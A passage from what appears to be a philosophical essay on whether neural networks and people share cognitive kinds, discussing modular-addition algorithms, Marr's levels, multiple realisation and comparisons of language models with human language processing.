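The obvious reply is to allow only simple translations. Most researchers use linear ones, which calculate a quantity as a weighted sum of activations. These work for Fourier features, since each cosine and sine is such a sum. Allowing only linear translations would also exclude the elaborate ones in Sutter and colleagues' experiment. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes networks encode information linearly, and that without this assumption there is no principled way to balance a translation's simplicity against its accuracy. The restriction also doesn't fully answer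 Méloux and colleagues, because the ambiguities they found did not depend on allowing unlimited translations.

Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard take another approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), connecting the question to generalisation and prediction. On their approach, a good translation should keep working for inputs and interventions that were not used to find it. This requires more than a good fit, and it suits the purpose of a kind, which is to support inferences to new cases.

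Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may not mind if another description would work equally well. Uniqueness matters more for classification. Two compatible descriptions are no problem, because a network can belong to two kinds at once, as a dog can be both a mammal and a pet. But if the network computes a carry according to one description and doesn't according to another, and both descriptions pass every test, the tests have not established whether the network shares that step with a person.

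### Does anything other than our interests select the grain?

Even with a perfect test, someone has to choose which description to try. Clock and Pizza networks match at one level of detail and differ at another, and neither result is a mistake, which might suggest that kinds depend on our choice.

Stephen Yablo's pigeon example in *Mental Causation* (1992) suggests that our freedom is more limited. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. "It was scarlet" is too specific to be the best explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. "It was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a green one. We choose to ask why the pigeon pecked, but once we ask that, the facts about the pigeon determine that redness is the best explanation.

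The same holds for networks. The difference between Clock and Pizza is unnecessary detail if we ask why a trained network gives 13 for 55 + 71, but it matters if we ask why a Pizza network fails most sums when it has only one circle left. The coarser description can't explain the second fact, whatever our interests are.

The possible descriptions don't form a single scale from coarse to fine, because an abstract description can exclude a network that a more detailed one includes. McCracken and colleagues note that networks can in principle solve modular addition with a single frequency, although such solutions barely separate right answers from wrong ones and appeared only at the edge of their search over training settings. A network that added angles on one circle would be a Clock, but it would not fit their more abstract algorithm, which calls for several frequencies.

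Some descriptions differ in how much context they include, rather than in how much detail. *Marr's Three Levels*, a paper by the philosopher Ron McClamrock, gives the example of a processor storing a number in memory. At one point in a program, this operation sets the carry digit of a sum, and at another, the same operation adds a letter to a line of text. Which of these it does depends on the rest of the program, so leaving out detail about the operation would never reveal it. A criterion based only on an abstract match between mechanisms can miss this difference, just as it can miss that a modulo 7 network has become part of a calendar.

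We would have the strongest case that a grain is independent of our interests if many useful predictions depended on it at once. Systems alike at that grain would also make similar errors, respond similarly to damage and find the same new tasks easy. Khalidi describes kinds as clusters of connected properties, so on his account we would expect this of a real kind. In modular addition, different predictions have so far depended on different grains, so researchers have not found a grain like this.

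## Is there a single right level at all?

All the criteria so far take Marr's levels for granted. But psychologists were already arguing in 1985 about which level a description of a neural network belongs to.

### Algorithm or implementation?

David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed a network model of memory in which each memory is a pattern spread over many units. The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied that memories probably are spread out this way, but that this is a fact about implementation. He thought psychologists should work at the computational level.

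In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where they placed their own model and most other theories in psychology. Psychologists want to know which problems are hard, how long they take and how noise affects performance, and the answers depend on the algorithm. For example, two sorting methods can produce the same ordered list, but one may slow down far more than the other as lists get longer.

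Other critics objected, more subtly, that network models might be like assembly code and traditional theories like Pascal, so that both describe the same process. Programmers write in a readable language such as Pascal, and a compiler translates the program into assembly code, which is closer to what the machine executes. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that a Pascal program and its assembly code match exactly only because the compiler makes them match. If someone writes directly in assembly code, there may be no equivalent Pascal program. They preferred a comparison with physics, where Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory and is easier to use, but fails in some situations.

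The comparison with physics suits the Clock algorithm well. Nobody compiled Nanda and colleagues' network from a Clock program, and the Clock formula fits the network's scores closely but not perfectly. The analysis by He and colleagues also shows where the approximation fails, in the extra support their network gives to x + x and y + y.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), returned to the idea that networks are only implementation. They count a level as cognitive if its states represent things in the world. Someone who proposes a network theory of the mind can then claim either that the mind's representations themselves interact as the units of a network do, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought was false, or only that the brain is a network, which leaves open how the mind works. They pointed out that a VAX, a computer of the time, is also a network of elements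 that switch when their input passes a threshold, but it is a conventional computer at the level where it handles data.

By this test, the Clock algorithm is more than implementation, because positions on the circles stand for numbers. Single neurons are harder to place. A neuron in He and colleagues' network may contribute most to a wrong answer, and only the neurons' combined vote gives the right one. We could say that each neuron represents the sum badly and so is part of the algorithm, or that only the vote represents the sum and the neurons are part of the implementation. No measurement of the network seems able to show which description is right.

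Modern networks now show much of the behaviour that researchers once treated as evidence that people think by manipulating symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) suggests that a system of symbols may still be the right computational-level account of the problem people solve, with something like a neural network approximating the solution. Addition, for example, has symbolic rules, but trained networks can follow them closely by using waves.

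Marr's levels are also hard to separate in language models. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" for these models because any line drawn between levels has to be justified. Ku and colleagues find the scheme useful but agree that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

They discuss the circles that networks form for cyclical data under implementation, alongside methods from neuroscience, but they put a helix for musical pitch under the algorithmic level because researchers inferred it from a language model's judgements of how similar two notes are. Both findings concern the shape of a model's representations, and the main difference is whether researchers looked inside the model or asked it questions. A level that depends on how researchers found something can't decide whether two systems share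 a cognitive kind.

Other writers think Marr had too few levels. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, restores the level of mechanisms from Marr's 1976 paper and calls it the architecture. According to Poggio, Marr later dropped that level partly for simplicity. Chandaria and colleagues instead divide the implementation level into three: a system's internal causal structure, the functions of the organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. Saying that an AI system and a person have "the same implementation" could therefore mean that they match in any one of these three.

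Marr's levels can still be useful even with blurred boundaries, because the function a network computes is clearly different from the silicon that runs it. But whether two networks have the same algorithm may depend on whether we count the neurons as part of the algorithm or part of its implementation.

### When the parts matter

The usual reason for ignoring physical parts is multiple realisation. Putnam used it to argue that pain is not a single type of brain state, and Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science above physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he reasoned that if a capacity takes many physical forms, the only physical description that covers them all is a long list of alternatives, such as "this brain state, or that circuit, or ...". Such a list is unlikely to appear in a law of physics, so psychology needs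 kinds of its own.

Pylyshyn gave an example from the United States, where the emergency number is 911. Someone sees a car accident, hurries to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. If we know what the person saw and wants to do, we can predict that they will dial another 1. A description of nerves and muscles would miss this pattern, because there are countless physical ways to learn the number, notice an accident and press a key.

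David Lewis had already suggested a reply in 1969. Pain can be one physical state in people and another in molluscs without contradiction, just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week. For arithmetic, this would give us "addition in people" and "addition in GPT-J", with no guarantee that a finding about one holds for the other. Colin Klein similarly argued in 2008 that although steel and glass can both be brittle, little of what scientists discover about brittle steel applies to brittle glass. If addition is like brittleness, it is a useful description but a poor kind. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett, who defend multiple realisation, observe that scientists sometimes split a kind when they discover different mechanisms and sometimes keep it, depending on what their theories need.

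Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that genuine multiple realisation is rarer than most philosophers assume. Marion Godman's review of *The Multiple Realization Book* sets out their test, which has four conditions:

1. Two things belong to the same kind in one system of classification.
2. They belong to different kinds in another.
3. The features that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first.
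4. The difference is not just ordinary variation within the kind.

A wind-up watch and a quartz watch are two realisations of timekeeping. Both tell the time by releasing stored energy at a controlled rate, but they store and control it differently. A difference in colour would not make two watches different realisations, because colour plays no part in telling the time, and a watch that runs slow is still the same kind of watch. By the same reasoning, mechanical and electronic cash registers are two realisations of column addition, because gears and transistors are different means of storing and carrying digits.

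Godman agrees with most of this, but not with the argument that the rewired ferrets lack the normal visual capacity because they see less well. Godman replies that psychologists study working memory as one capacity even though people differ in how good theirs is, much as someone who is bad at sums can still add.

For arithmetic, the speed of neurons or chips mostly doesn't matter for classification. A faster chip returns the same answers sooner, but the same sums are still harder than others. The speed of the parts can still be evidence about the algorithm. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that a brain is unlikely to run any procedure that needs more than about one step per millisecond.

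A chip's number format can matter for one version of an algorithm and not for another. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, and in bfloat16, a compact format common in AI, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. If a Clock network uses only frequency 1, then for 55 + 71 modulo 113 the right answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbour, 14, scores 0.998. Both scores become 1 in bfloat16, so they no longer distinguish the two answers. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, the right answer leads by too much for this rounding to matter.

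Rounding also affects some kinds of arithmetic more than others. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) found that low-precision transformers could still add integers adequately but became much worse at adding up many numbers and at multiplication.

Rounding errors during training can stop a network's learning before it finds a general method. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* found that using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers in the final step of the calculation delayed this and improved performance on new sums.

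Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, avoided the problem without using more digits. As a network becomes confident, the standard formula for its error adds a tiny number to 1, and the computer rounds the result back to 1. They rewrote the formula so that the tiny number is not lost. On a harder task, a² + b² modulo 97, the standard formula caused test accuracy to fall suddenly from 61% to 23%, while accuracy rose to 85% with the rewritten one.

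The two formulas are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but on a real chip they give two different training procedures. We could attribute the difference to the algorithm or to the implementation. This choice matters less when we classify finished networks, because two networks that both use the Clock algorithm share an algorithm however they learned it.

The two sides of the 1980s debate disagreed about which level damage and noise belong to. Rumelhart and McClelland put the effects of noise at the algorithmic level. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated sensitivity to physical damage as a matter of implementation, and so as irrelevant to psychological theory. But there are several kinds of damage. If someone removes a frequency from a Clock network, we can use the algorithm to predict what will go wrong. If someone deletes neurons at random, the effect depends on how widely the network spreads its computation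 across neurons, which varied among Sager and colleagues' networks even though they shared an algorithm. If a chip develops a fault, the effect depends on the hardware, because the same circuits usually compute many artificial neurons in turn. In a brain, losing neurons is the same as damaging the hardware, because the neurons are the hardware.

### Wings, pets and fear

Aizawa and Gillett's observation suggests that the right level may depend on what a classification is for. Khalidi's example of bird and aeroplane wings, from the discussion of *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, illustrates this. An engineer studying lift can learn from both, but a biologist studying how bird wings evolved learns nothing from aeroplane wings.

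Paul Griffiths argues in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* (2004) that a category is natural only relative to a particular range of properties. The category of domestic pets is useless for studying physiology, since goldfish and dogs have little physiology in common that other animals lack, but it might be useful for a theory of domestication.

Griffiths also explains why categories based on function tend to be poor guides to mechanism. Biologists distinguish homologies, similarities inherited from a common ancestor, from analogies, which arise when unrelated structures adapt to the same role. Bat wings and bird wings have similar aerodynamic properties but very different internal structures. Fear in people and rats has a common origin, and neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human fear by studying rats. Fear in rats and octopuses has the same function, but we have much less reason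 to expect the same mechanism. Griffiths concludes that analogies are shallow, because mechanisms are more likely to differ the deeper one looks.

Addition in people and in Nanda and colleagues' network looks like an analogy, since neither inherited its method from the other or from a common source. Griffiths's rule would lead us to expect that the two reach the same answers by different means, which fits what researchers have found. Language models are a less clear case because the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in their activity come from the numbers people write. They therefore inherit something from human arithmetic, though apparently only our notation and not the mechanism we use to add.

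Weiskopf, in *Computation as the Boundary of the Cognitive* (2024), argues against giving the computational level a special status. Khalidi's case for that level relies partly on the idea that we classify cognitive systems by their function. But psychologists also define algorithms and representations by what they do, and some descriptions of neurons are just as abstract, so functionalism does not single out any of Marr's levels. Weiskopf adds that if cognition belonged only to the computational level, there would be no cognitive processes, because a description at that level gives the inputs, the outputs and principles connecting them, but no steps.

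His main example is category learning, in which people may begin with a prototype and later rely on particular examples they remember. A computational-level model can explain why this change makes sense when a category contains an exception. But the model takes as given the two types of representation, which researchers discovered at the algorithmic level. Children's arithmetic involves a similar change, from counting to remembering. To explain why a child stops counting, it helps to know that recall is faster and takes less attention, but we also have to know that counting and recall are different processes.

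People who study language models also classify them for different purposes. Kelly holds that the algorithm determines what kind of system a language model is. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to establish whether it has anything like beliefs or intentions, and that researchers should start from its behaviour. These positions conflict only if a single classification has to settle both what kind of system a model is and whether it has such states.

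### What each kind of match predicts

Suppose two people add modulo 113. One adds in columns and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. The other uses the Clock algorithm by hand, with a protractor, a table of cosines and the same five frequencies as Nanda and colleagues' network. Both people compute the same function as the network, but only the second also shares its algorithm, at a fairly fine grain. The two people are physically alike, and neither shares the network's physical make-up.

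The table gives the predictions we could make about one system from another if they matched in only one respect. (It treats a shared algorithm as including the same frequencies.)

| Prediction | Same function | Same algorithm | Same type of physical parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to 58 + 37 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The likeliest wrong answers | No | Yes | No |
| The effect of losing one frequency | No | Yes | No |
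| Whether the system can switch to modulus 114 | No | No | No |
| The effects of alcohol or a faulty chip | No | No | Partly |

All three systems should answer 95. If the column adder forgets to carry, the answer will be 85. For both the protractor user and the network, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 79 and 111, which are 16 places either side of 95. A teacher who knew the network's near misses could therefore predict the protractor user's mistakes but not the column adder's.

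Losing a frequency also affects both the network and the protractor user, but not the column adder, which uses no frequencies. Without frequency 52, the score for 95 falls from 5.00 to 4.00, while the score for 111 rises from 2.59 to 3.24. The gap shrinks from 2.41 to 0.76, so a much smaller error in measuring angles could produce the wrong answer.

Changing the modulus from 113 to 114 gives a different grouping that puts the two people together and the network apart, although one of the people shares the network's algorithm. The protractor user can divide the circle into 114 parts, and the column adder can subtract 114 instead of 113. The network can do neither, because its weights contain angles based on 113 and it has no symbol for the number 113, which it would need for sums modulo 114.

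It matters whether a system treats the modulus as something it can change. People can hold an instruction in memory and apply a procedure to new values, so the explanation belongs to the architecture, the level that Piccinini restores. Their brains are not the whole explanation, because someone could train a network on the same type of chip to take the modulus as an extra input.

Knowing a system's physical parts lets us make other predictions. Alcohol should make both people less accurate, whichever method they use, but it has no effect on a chip. To predict which sums the people will get wrong, we also need to know the algorithm.

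### Does pluralism avoid the question?

The example favours pluralism, the view that no level is right for every purpose. A cash register company can treat all adders that give correct totals as one kind. A teacher correcting a pupil's mistakes needs to know the pupil's method, and a neurologist has reason to group patients by the tissue they have lost.

One objection is that pluralism changes the subject. Someone who asks whether a network and a child share a capacity wants to know about the network and the child, but the pluralist responds by asking how the answer will be used.

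However, the purpose determines only which question we are asking, and the answer depends on the systems themselves. It is a fact that the network's near misses don't help a teacher predict the mistakes of a child who adds in columns. Griffiths's view works the same way, since pets aren't a natural category for physiology even if a physiologist wants them to be.

A more serious worry is that pluralism lets too many categories count as kinds. Griffiths calls a category minimally natural if it supports better-than-chance predictions, and he acknowledges that very many categories do. He therefore asks for much more, ideally very reliable predictions about a wide range of properties. By that standard, some classifications are better than others even though none is right for every purpose. Knowing that two systems both compute addition tells us little beyond what answers they will give, but knowing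 that they use the same algorithm also lets us predict their errors and some effects of damage. A psychologist of arithmetic therefore has good reason to classify systems by algorithm rather than by function, provided that the classification also includes architecture for questions about learning new tasks.

Pluralism is less helpful when people share a purpose but still disagree about the level. Khalidi and Weiskopf both want to explain cognition. Khalidi expects the best explanations to concern what a capacity is for and how a creature came to have it, while Weiskopf thinks theories of concepts, including computational ones, keep having to return to representations and processes. They can't both be right about which level has the most useful generalisations, and only further work in psychology can show who is.

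## What do the rival criteria say about language models and language?

Researchers disagree much more about language than about arithmetic. In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article on what language models can teach linguists, with 25 commentaries and a reply. At least two commentaries used Marr's levels to criticise the article.

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models can serve as "model systems", which researchers can experiment on to get ideas about how people learn and process language. They don't think that the models replace theories of grammar, but they also reject the view that the models are as irrelevant to linguists as jet engines are to people who study birds.

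### Agreement and convergence

A language model's probabilities are a poor direct measure of its grammar. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (2<sup>−49</sup> against 2<sup>−55</sup>), because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". In tests like this, GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular, while people get about 85% right.

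A model might still be using a crude rule that happens to work. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues tested this by training models on text in which every verb came right after its subject, so the text never showed whether verbs agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. The trained models made verbs agree with the subject, as people do.

Futrell and Mahowald infer matching mechanisms from matching behaviour using what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. When a solution to a problem has to satisfy many constraints, few solutions exist, so two systems that solve the problem are likely to have arrived at similar ones. Sorting a list of numbers involves few constraints, and dozens of algorithms do it. Recognising objects involves many, and networks that engineers built to do it turned out to have edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Futrell and Mahowald expect language to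 be more like vision than like sorting.

Addition is presumably more like sorting. If the principle is right, we should expect networks and people to add in different ways, and we can infer little about language from the difference. But the principle only makes a match likely, and it doesn't specify the level of detail at which the two solutions should match.

### Objections at each level

Resnik (2026) argues in *Are Language Models Models?* that language models are useful tools but poor models of people at all three of Marr's levels. Resnik holds that a model must have parts and relations that correspond to those in the thing it models.

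He covers the implementation level in only a paragraph. Today's networks descend from the work of researchers who deliberately gave up biological detail to improve performance, and the networks' designers have made little use of what neuroscientists have learned since.

At the algorithmic level, Resnik argues against convergence. He thinks language is hard because it breaks up into very different subproblems, not because a single problem has many constraints. Similar problems can also have different solutions, as when sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. Resnik imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists within a year. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours, and he calls the inference from their ability to a humanlike brain the "argument from amazingness".

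At the computational level, he objects that a theory of what language models and people both compute would still have to be connected to an algorithm that a brain could run in real time. He also doubts that one elegant theory will cover everything people do with language, because evolution adapts what already exists instead of redesigning it.

Futrell and Mahowald answer in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) by denying that people process language as a set of separate subproblems. They cite experiments in which listeners use several kinds of information together. In one, by Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues, people heard "Put the apple on the towel in the box". If they could see only one apple, they often glanced at an empty towel, as if the apple should go there. They rarely did this if there were two apples and one was already on a towel. What they saw almost immediately affected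 how they understood the grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a group of easily studied sharks. The scientists could find out what catching prey requires, and whether some more abstract description fits both animals. Futrell and Mahowald would take up "cognitive xenobiology" for the same reason.

This is a good defence of studying language models, but it allows for a system to be informative without sharing a mechanism with people, so usefulness to linguists is not evidence of a shared cognitive kind. Resnik's medical example is closer to what a shared kind requires. Researchers study tumours in mice and influenza in ferrets, rather than the reverse, because they already know that mice share cancer-related pathways with people and that ferrets have lungs similar to ours.

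Researchers have only a little knowledge of that sort about language. Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Yair Lakretz and colleagues in which the way a network represented grammar led to new, correct predictions about people. They also point to similarities between attention heads and a theory of human memory called cue-based retrieval. In this theory, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a noun with suitable properties, and similar nouns can interfere. An attention head also picks out earlier words by how well they match what the current word calls for. According to the University of Michigan, Richard Lewis, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, has found that the models' retrieval patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do that.

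### What a word's probability leaves out

Most comparisons between language models and readers use only the model's output, in the form of surprisal. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and each further halving of the probability adds 1. Researchers have found in many languages that people generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

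Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, accept these findings but compare them to an episode from the 1960s, when psychologists hoped to predict a sentence's difficulty from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. The theory got some broad patterns right but failed on many details. Nair and Phillips think surprisal has the same weakness, because it indicates which words will be difficult but not what a reader does when reaching them.

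A word's probability leaves out timing, among other things, because it is the same however long the reader has had to think. The phrases "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served" contain the same words, but people are much less likely to say the second about a restaurant. In one experiment that Nair and Phillips cite, people's brain responses to a verb reflected who was doing what to whom only if they had some extra time before the verb arrived.

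Nair and Phillips also mention a different type of model, based on predictive coding, in which each level of a system predicts the activity of the level below and passes on the errors. Nair and Resnik helped to build one for reading, and it predicts reading times about as well as language models of similar size. Two different mechanisms therefore fit the same human data, so we can't tell from the fit which of them people use.

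Some researchers would reply that surprisal was meant only as a computational-level theory. But *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out that anyone who picks a language model because its surprisals fit human data has already chosen a particular algorithm. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) spells out a further assumption, that the model's probabilities approximate those of a language model inside the reader's head. A fit to reading times can't be the only evidence for that assumption.

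### Cousins or aliens?

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks the similarities go deeper, because learning to predict leads both people and models to process information in similar ways. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, he described language models as our "cognitive cousins" rather than an alien intelligence.

Part of his case is that language models show effects that psychologists discovered in people decades ago. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers stumble at "fell" because they have taken "raced" as the main verb. Models also have trouble there. Because psychologists know why people stumble, Sripada infers that models have a similar mechanism. But a system that had only learned which English words tend to follow others would also find "fell" unlikely. Nair and Phillips cite a large study by Kuan-Jung Huang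 and colleagues (2024), which found no evidence that surprisal, or how unlikely a word is in context, explains how difficult such sentences are for people.

Sripada's work on conflict tasks is stronger evidence because it looks inside the model. In the best-known conflict task, the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match, because they read the word automatically and this interferes with naming the colour.

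His laboratory built a version for Gemma 2B, a small Google model that had only been trained to predict text. The prompt is "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The researchers then add a rule that swaps red and blue, so that the model has to override its habit. Sripada reports that:

- the habit and the rule act through different causal pathways in the network
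- the model shows the standard human effects, including one in which conflict on one trial affects performance on the next
- further training that strengthens the habit has the effects the theory predicts
- making the rule very long, which should also tax a person, does harm only when the rule and the habit conflict.

He gave no effect sizes in the interview, but the effect can be much larger in models than in people. *CogBattery* (2026) gave written Stroop problems to a large set of language models. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Larger models did better. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) found in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that leading models of the time failed the task as the list of words got longer, and concluded that transformers lack the control people have over their attention.

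Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found results closer to Sripada's. Twelve of 13 models that take both images and text did better on a conflict trial if the previous trial had also involved conflict, as people do. In one of the models, Hu identified a group of features whose removal caused many more errors on conflict trials but hardly affected other trials. This suggests that part of the model deals specifically with conflict, though it may not work as the human equivalent does.

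The evidence on memory is similarly mixed. Sripada notes that models, like people, favour the first and last words of a list. But in *CogBattery*, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words after one presentation, compared with 7.2 for people. People then gained about 1.5 words with each repetition, while the models did not improve. A model that still has the list in its context doesn't need to memorise it, so it may favour the same words as people while using a very different kind of memory.

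Two other studies go beyond matching effects. *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) tracked how models' preferred answers changed from layer to layer. Where people would be expected to feel torn between answers, the models favoured the wrong one in early layers, and these changes across layers predicted measures of human processing better than the final output alone. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and several transformers on the same task. They varied how diverse and repetitive the examples were, which affects whether a learner applies a rule to new cases or recalls old ones. People and transformers responded to these changes in very similar ways.

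Sripada and Lewis also compare the transformer to a production system, the kind of architecture many classical researchers attribute to people. If they are right, language models are closer to people in functional architecture than they look. But Sripada notes that production systems can compute anything computable, so sharing that general format is a weak constraint. The two systems would also need similar basic operations and limits.

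Language models differ in how they process words. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied how they process a word that appears again later in a text. In base models, trained only to predict text, repetition made the word easier to process however much text came in between. In models further trained to follow instructions, the benefit faded with distance, and in larger ones it became a disadvantage. A claim that "language models" share a process with people should therefore specify which models, even when their architecture is the same.

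### Could both follow the same grammar?

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that it is too quick to conclude that models and people differ on the grounds that grammar is a system of symbols and rules while neural networks work by continuous activations. Networks can also produce new sentences, an ability that once seemed to require symbols. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training text, and the models generally follow the rules of syntax in new text.

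On this view, grammar describes the problem that both systems solve, and neither needs symbols to solve it. People also depart from strict rules. In some tests with invented words, networks trained to learn new tasks matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did. So finding that a language model's mechanism isn't symbolic doesn't show that it differs from ours.

Futrell and Mahowald reach a similar position using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though few have ever thought about it and the belief probably doesn't correspond to any particular thing in their heads. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. Grammar could be a real pattern in this sense in both brains and networks. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models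 of language?*, similarly hold that language models can be good scientific models of parts of language even if they don't reveal all its mechanisms.

This makes a shared grammar easier to establish but less informative. Quine's Danish boys also spoke the same English but were guided by different grammars. People and models may also differ in how they come to know a language. People learn from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large models learn from trillions, and models trained on human amounts of text are less impressive. Critics add that a network might learn languages that no human community could have, such as ones with rules based on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald reply that models learned every such "impossible" version of English less easily than real English, and that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian.

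### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to compare understanding in people and models without requiring the same mechanism. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three tiers, each of which depends on a particular type of organisation inside a network:

1. **Conceptual understanding** requires a feature that connects many descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responds most strongly only to that bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it *was* the bridge, so the feature affects what the model writes.
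2. **State-of-the-world understanding** requires links between features that represent facts, such as Michael Jordan's being a basketball player, and that change when the situation changes.
3. **Principled understanding** requires a compact circuit like the one that replaced memorised sums in modular addition.

The tiers exclude Block's machine because nothing connects its stored conversations. But in a language model, the higher tiers don't replace cruder mechanisms. The model may also recite passages from its training text, follow statistics about short sequences of words, and use shortcuts that work only in familiar cases. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and think models diverge from people because of it.

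It is not obvious whether this makes a model's understanding a separate kind or a variety of the same kind. The tiers suggest one kind, because a person who adds modulo 113 by carrying digits and a network that adds angles can both have principled understanding. Both connect thousands of sums through a general method. The criterion therefore requires more than computing the same function, but it doesn't require the same algorithm, much like Davies's test for a common cause. The motley mix, by contrast, concerns which algorithms a system runs and how its architecture combines them. It seems to separate two varieties of understanding within the broader kind, which also suits Beckmann and Queloz's aim of comparing AI understanding with our own.

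But if a model mixes enough mechanisms, the broader kind may support few predictions. A person who understands a principle can usually apply it when someone rewords the question. A model might have a circuit for the principle and still answer through a shortcut that fails on the new wording. To know when to trust an answer, we would then need to know which mechanism produced it. People mix methods too, as children do when they work out some sums by counting and recall others, so the difference is partly one of degree.

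### The criteria applied

The table gives the most plausible verdict under each criterion. "Language" covers several abilities, and some verdicts hold for only one of them.

| What has to match | Verdict | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The function | A close match for producing grammatical text, a poorer one for reading word by word | Which function counts as language |
| The function and the reason for it | Partial | Whether training can supply the reason |
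| Common causes behind related answers | Probably a match for subject–verb agreement | How far this extends beyond grammar |
| The algorithm | Unknown, with some similarities in memory retrieval | What algorithm people use |
| The functional architecture | Probably no match | Which human limits are basic |
| The physical parts | No match | None |

Saying that a language model's function is just to predict the next token would prove too much, as the argument from Orr and colleagues' demon did. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. But how we divide up the function does matter, because a model can match people on one ability and not on another. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that base models' probabilities distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, although the models apparently can't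 say which is which when asked.

On the full reading of the computational level, further training changes the verdict. A base model has learned only to continue text, whereas people use language to tell, ask and persuade. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so some of the chatbot's abilities exist because they helped someone. Khalidi's emphasis on history could still count against grouping the chatbot with people, because children don't learn to talk that way.

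The common-cause criterion has the best evidence of any criterion below the level of function. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity made it worse at choosing the right verb form, and other studies have found circuits for agreement. People also seem to have a general mechanism, since they can make verbs agree with nouns they have only just learned. There is no comparable evidence for most of what people do with language, such as working out what a speaker is hinting at.

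Pylyshyn's timing test seems to count against a shared algorithm. Readers slow down at "fell", while a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. However, *Signatures of human-like processing* suggests that the model's preferred answer may settle in an earlier layer for easy words than for hard ones. It isn't clear whether settling in a later layer should count as taking more steps.

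Most of the evidence about models' internal workings comes from English and from models much smaller than today's best, so it may not apply to the systems people now talk to. Similar evidence about people is harder to get, because researchers can change a model's representation of "keys" to "key" and see whether the verb changes, but they can't yet do the same with a human reader.
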